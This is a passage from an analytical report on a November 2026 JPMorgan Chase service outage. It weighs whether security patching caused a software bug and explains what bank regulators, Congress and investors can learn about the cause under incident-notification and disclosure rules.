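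Collins and Itzchakov both have products to sell, and neither said he knew what had happened inside Chase. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the two earlier failures suggest that time is only part of the problem. CrowdStrike could have repeated its 12 test cases for another month without finding the bug, because they all had the same gap, and RBS needed a specific test that nobody had thought to run.

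A staged release would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's update despite the poor testing. But it is one of the hardest steps to keep in an emergency, because the remaining machines stay open to attack while the bank watches the first few.

Pat Opet, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security, had described this dilemma four months before the outage. In *The Summer I Turned Pretty*, a July 2026 webcast with Michael Cembalest, an investment strategist at the bank, Opet explained that companies have many automated tools for finding vulnerabilities but far fewer for fixing them. A fix means putting new software into use, and the bank has to test thoroughly that it does not break anything else. Opet called this "a very careful process" at companies like his, where customers depend on uninterrupted service.

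He also recommended that companies speed up their software releases so that they could put new code into use "at will". According to the bank's own analysis, just updating its open-source software (code that outsiders publish for anyone to use) to the latest versions would remove half of the serious flaws.

There were good reasons for that advice. Cembalest cited a survey in which 61% of reported incidents involved an available patch that the organization had not installed. Many security staff had held back because they did not want to disrupt work. Opet said that organizations that put uninterrupted service ahead of fixing flaws would have to reconsider. He also acknowledged that patching can itself cause incidents in which customers lose service, just as they would in an attack.

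Opet's remarks are better evidence about Chase than comments from outside executives, because he was responsible for security there. They show that the bank knew about the danger and favored faster releases, but not that it skipped tests in November. His emphasis on careful testing suggests that it did not.

### Four readings of the Chase outage

The public statements about Chase fit at least four explanations of the outage, each of which would leave different traces in the bank's records. All four are consistent with Chase's denial that the outage was cyber-related, if the bank meant that nobody had attacked it.

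| Reading | Chase: a software bug | Reported to Congress: patches caused it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch contained the bug | True | True | Faulty lines that first appear in the patch |
| The patch, or the load from installing it, exposed an old bug | True | True of the trigger, but not of the root cause | Faulty lines that are older than the patch, and a test that fails only with the patch or the extra load |
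| Patching overloaded the system | Loose wording | True | Restart logs and queue lengths, with no program error |
| The bug had nothing to do with patching | True | False for Chase | A bug with another trigger, and no patch involved |

If the patch contained the bug, Chase and the people who briefed Congress were describing the same event, and Dimon's reported remark would fit too. Chase's change records would list a security patch on the failed system, or on one connected to it, before the problems began. Engineers could compare the code before and after the patch. If removing the patch restored service, that would be good evidence that the patch was involved, but it wouldn't prove that the patch contained the bug, because removing it might also stop failures caused by an old bug it had exposed.

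A faulty patch from a large supplier would probably have disrupted other banks too, as CrowdStrike's update did, but only Chase confirmed an outage of its own on November 16. If a patch caused the outage, it was more likely one for Chase's own code, or one that conflicted with something particular to Chase's systems.

CrowdStrike's failure is a good model for a patch that exposes an old bug, even though its update was not strictly a patch. If Chase's systems failed the same way, the root cause would be the old bug, but people who blamed patching would still be right that the outage would not have happened that day without the patch. Dimon's word "mistake" would fit less well, unless he meant that the staff should have tested the change better. To confirm this explanation, engineers would need to find the bug in an older copy of the program and run that copy with and without the patch. To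 test whether extra load caused the failure instead, they could take some machines out of service in a test environment and see whether the failure returned.

Overload is the least likely of the four. If it was the cause, the official's complaint about pushing through many patches at once would be almost literally true, but Chase would have been wrong to call the cause a bug in both its post and its spokesman's statement. That is possible if an engineer reported a "software problem" and someone in the press office changed it to "bug". The records would show many machines restarting, a growing queue, and a recovery once the machines came back, without anyone having to correct a program afterwards.

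It is also quite possible that the bug had nothing to do with security patches. Chase described a 2010 outage in similar terms, long before AI models were finding flaws in bank software. A spokeswoman said it was "a technical issue, software issue" and that fraud was not the cause, according to Digital Transactions' *Chase’s Outage*. Large banks had failures like this before 2026, and Chase's wording is little evidence of what caused this one.

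Dimon's reported remark doesn't rule this out, because the upgrade could have added a feature or replaced an aging program. If so, what Congress reportedly heard would be wrong about Chase but could still be right about the NSA.

Proving that no patch was involved would be harder than proving that one was. Investigators would have to check months of changes, including those to connected systems, because a clean change log for the weekend before the outage would not be enough. They could settle the question more easily if they traced the bug to code from an ordinary upgrade and reproduced the failure without any of the recent patches.

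Even proof that a patch caused the outage would not show whether AI had found the flaw that the patch fixed. Suppliers' security notices often credit the person or company that reported a flaw, and sometimes the tool they used. If Chase's own staff had found the flaw with Mythos, the evidence might exist only in the bank's internal records.

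## What regulators and Congress can find out about the cause

Chase holds most of the records that could settle which explanation is right. Bank regulators can demand them, and a congressional committee can try to obtain them. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published anything about the cause, and what members of Congress reportedly heard in private came from conversations rather than Chase's records.

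### The first inquiries

The Treasury and the OCC reportedly called banks on the day of the outage and asked whether the problem was contained and whether it was an attack. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter for the banking regulators' calls, but only one of them for the Treasury's inquiries.

Those were the urgent questions, because an attacker inside one bank might also be inside others. But Chase could have given the same reassuring answers whether its bug was ten years old or had arrived with a patch that weekend. The regulators may also have asked what had changed on the bank's systems, though the two sources didn't mention it. Clayton's testimony that week was no more specific about Chase.

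### What Maxine Waters asked for

Representative Maxine Waters of California is the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees the bank regulators. On the day of the outage, she urged banks to tell the public promptly what had gone wrong, which services had failed and when they would be fixed (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions*, 2026). She also wanted regulators to hold banks accountable and make sure any harmed customers were "made whole", and promised that her committee would use every tool it had.

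Chase provided a little of this information the same afternoon, in its short explanation and end-of-day target. It has not published a list of the services that failed.

Waters also complained that the Trump administration had scaled back bank supervision. Reduced supervision may affect how hard regulators press Chase now, but her statement gives no evidence that closer supervision would have prevented the outage.

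Waters had little power to investigate on her own in November, because the majority party controls a House committee's hearings and subpoenas. Her promise will be easier to judge after Democrats take over the House in January 2027, because she is in line to lead the committee.

### The December hearings

The main bank regulators appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on December 1. The witnesses listed in the committee Democrats' *Oversight of Prudential Regulators* included Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision; Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC; and Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

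But four days earlier, the OCC had closed United Fidelity Bank in Indiana, which was estimated to cost the deposit insurance fund $1.83 billion. Donovan's *The failure none of the regulators mentioned* (2026) describes written statements about capital rules, stress tests and insurance premiums, and reports no discussion of the Chase outage. According to the summary of PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill Bank Regulators Over United Fidelity Failure* (2026), lawmakers also asked how to handle "disruptions across banks". That could include Chase, but the summary doesn't name it.

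One of Gould's requests was that Congress affirm the agencies' authority over core processors, the companies that run ledgers and other central systems for many banks. That authority could matter in a case like Chase's, because if a supplier wrote the software that failed, the OCC might need the supplier's records as well as the bank's. Gould's request was general, though, and nothing connects it to the outage.

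For the next day, the House Oversight Committee scheduled a hearing on a closer subject, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), about responding to "AI-enabled cyber incidents". The phrase seems to refer to attacks carried out with AI, not outages that companies cause while defending themselves, and the committee's notice does not mention Chase.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent the FDIC specific questions about United Fidelity, including how many of the bank's deposits had been uninsured, and asked for answers by December 4. No similar letter about the Chase outage seems to be public, nor does any subpoena or penalty over the outage. Regulators do much of their work in private, so this is only weak evidence that nobody is investigating.

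### The 36-hour rule

Since May 2022, US banks have had to tell their main federal regulator about serious computer failures. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC set this requirement in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The OCC's version was still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, in June 2026, and there is no sign that the agency has repealed it since.

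The rule defines a "computer-security incident" as an event that does actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. A bank must report such an incident if it has materially disrupted any one of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the company a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value
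- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States

An incident can fall under the definition without an attacker. Two commenters on the draft wanted the agencies to leave out incidents with non-malicious causes, but the agencies replied that the definition covers incidents "from whatever cause". Another commenter argued that a failed upgrade is not technically a computer-security incident. The agencies disagreed and kept "a failed system upgrade or change" in their list of examples, if it causes widespread outages for customers and employees. They also rejected a standard definition of "cybersecurity incident" as too narrow.

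An outage can therefore be a computer-security incident under the rule even if the bank truthfully calls it "not cyber-related". In a footnote, the agencies list "major computer-system failures" separately from "cyber-related interruptions", and their examples of the second are denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, and ransomware. Chase deals with these regulators constantly, so its spokesman may have been using "cyber-related" in the same way, which modestly supports the reading that he was denying an attack.

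The 36 hours start when the bank determines that it has had a reportable incident, which can be some time after the trouble begins. If Chase had determined this by 3:57 p.m. on Monday, when it blamed a software bug in a post on X, its deadline would have been no later than 3:57 a.m. on Wednesday. The rule also requires banks to report as soon as possible within the 36 hours.

### Did Chase have to report?

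JPMorgan Chase probably had to notify the OCC of the outage, although neither has said whether it did. The outage plainly harmed the availability of Chase's systems, so whether the bank had to give notice depends on whether the disruption was material.

The disruption lasted for hours and affected branch employees as well as customers. If Dimon's reported remark about a mistaken upgrade is accurate, the outage looks very much like the failed upgrade that the agencies give as an example.

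The best argument against a duty to report is Chase's description of the problem as a delay for "some customers". Chase has 86.6 million consumer customers, so a problem affecting several hundred thousand of them would still affect less than 1%. The rule sets no percentage, and the bank makes the first judgment about whether an incident must be reported. But one commenter had asked the agencies to exempt outages shorter than 48 hours, and the agencies declined to exclude particular kinds of incident.

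Meeting the first test is enough, and the other two are harder to meet. The agencies measure lost revenue against the whole company, and one afternoon's loss would be very small for JPMorgan Chase. A threat to national financial stability also seems unlikely, since other banks' own systems mostly kept working.

Chase also had little reason to withhold a notice. The agencies encourage banks to contact their regulator when in doubt, and they generally don't expect to take action over a notice that turns out to be unnecessary. Officials were already on the phone that day, so they would have learned little from a notice.

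Even proof that Chase filed a notice would not settle the dispute over the cause, because a faulty patch and an old bug are equally reportable if they do the same damage. The notice might name a suspected cause, but several commenters had warned that 36 hours was too short to understand an incident fully. An explanation written that early would have much the same weakness as the one that reportedly reached Congress by Tuesday.

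The notices could be more useful together than individually. The agencies said they collected them partly to compare incidents across banks. If banks usually follow up with a cause, the regulators may have the year-on-year figures on patch-related outages that the November debate lacked, and they could publish the totals without naming any bank.

### The records that would show the cause

An investigator would start with Chase's change log, which should show what staff installed, when and on which machines, and who approved it. An installation only a few hours after approval would suggest an emergency change. The test results attached to the change request would show whether anyone skipped a step.

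The incident timeline is engineers' running record of what they saw and tried. It would show which system failed first and what the engineers did just before service came back.

If the software came from a supplier, the supplier's other customers probably received the same security notices as Chase, so those notices are the evidence most likely to reach outsiders without the bank's help.

The most useful document would be the bank's own review, the kind large companies normally write after a serious failure. It should identify a root cause. A first version probably existed by December, and Dimon may have based his remark on it. The people who write such a review can make mistakes or go easy on themselves, so an examiner would check it against the logs.

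OCC examiners can ask for all of this. Federal law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve has similar powers over the parent company, and the agencies can examine many companies that provide services to banks.

A congressional committee can request the same records and subpoena them if the bank refuses, but an individual member can only request them. Customers who sued Chase might obtain some records through the court, but the bank could ask the judge to seal them. It might also argue that the review was privileged because lawyers had directed it.

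### Why most of it stays private

US bank supervision is confidential because banks answer examiners more frankly when they don't expect their answers to be published, and because a public list of a bank's weak systems would help attackers. The Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal records, exempts material related to bank examinations. The Act does not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, but a committee that receives them may agree to keep them private.

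The secrecy applies mainly to the regulators' findings and their exchanges with the bank. It doesn't generally stop a bank from describing its own failure, so Chase could publish a technical account as Microsoft did. The bank has presumably decided that the embarrassment, the legal risk or the help it would give attackers outweighs the benefit of publishing.

In August 2026, the OCC proposed loosening its rules on confidential supervisory information. According to OBA (2026), a bankers' association, the change would let banks that meet certain conditions share this information publicly without first notifying the agency. The OCC would also handle Freedom of Information requests faster and set a 25-year limit, after which information might lose its heightened protection. A file from November 2026 would reach that limit in late 2051.

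The FDIC has proposed similar changes. But according to *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, only the OCC would delete its warning that people who disclose non-public information without permission may be referred for criminal prosecution. If the OCC adopts its proposal, Chase would be freer to reveal what examiners concluded about the outage. It would not have to, though, and a bank is more likely to publish praise than criticism.

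The regulators' own conclusions could become public mainly through a formal penalty, because US agencies generally have to publish their final enforcement orders. These orders often describe weak controls in general terms and leave out the technical sequence of a failure. The UK regulators' findings on the RBS outage did trace that sequence day by day, but they were published in 2014, two years after the outage, so the OCC's silence after less than three weeks is not surprising.

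### When investors would have to be told

JPMorgan Chase also has duties to its shareholders, but they are narrower than its duties to the OCC. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The SEC's definition covers "unauthorized" events on a company's systems. A patch that the bank's own staff approved and installed would probably fall outside it, even if the patch failed badly.

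The theft of marketing data from Chase's vendors is the kind of event the SEC had in mind, because somebody broke in. But a list of customers' email addresses may not be material at a company of this size. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Even when the cybersecurity rule does not apply, a company must disclose material events and risks in its quarterly and annual reports. One day of delayed payments is unlikely to be material by itself, but it might be if it led to a large fine or large refunds, or exposed a weakness that would be expensive to fix. JPMorgan's next annual report, due in early 2027, could mention the outage as an example of its technology risks, but such passages are usually short and seldom name the software that failed.
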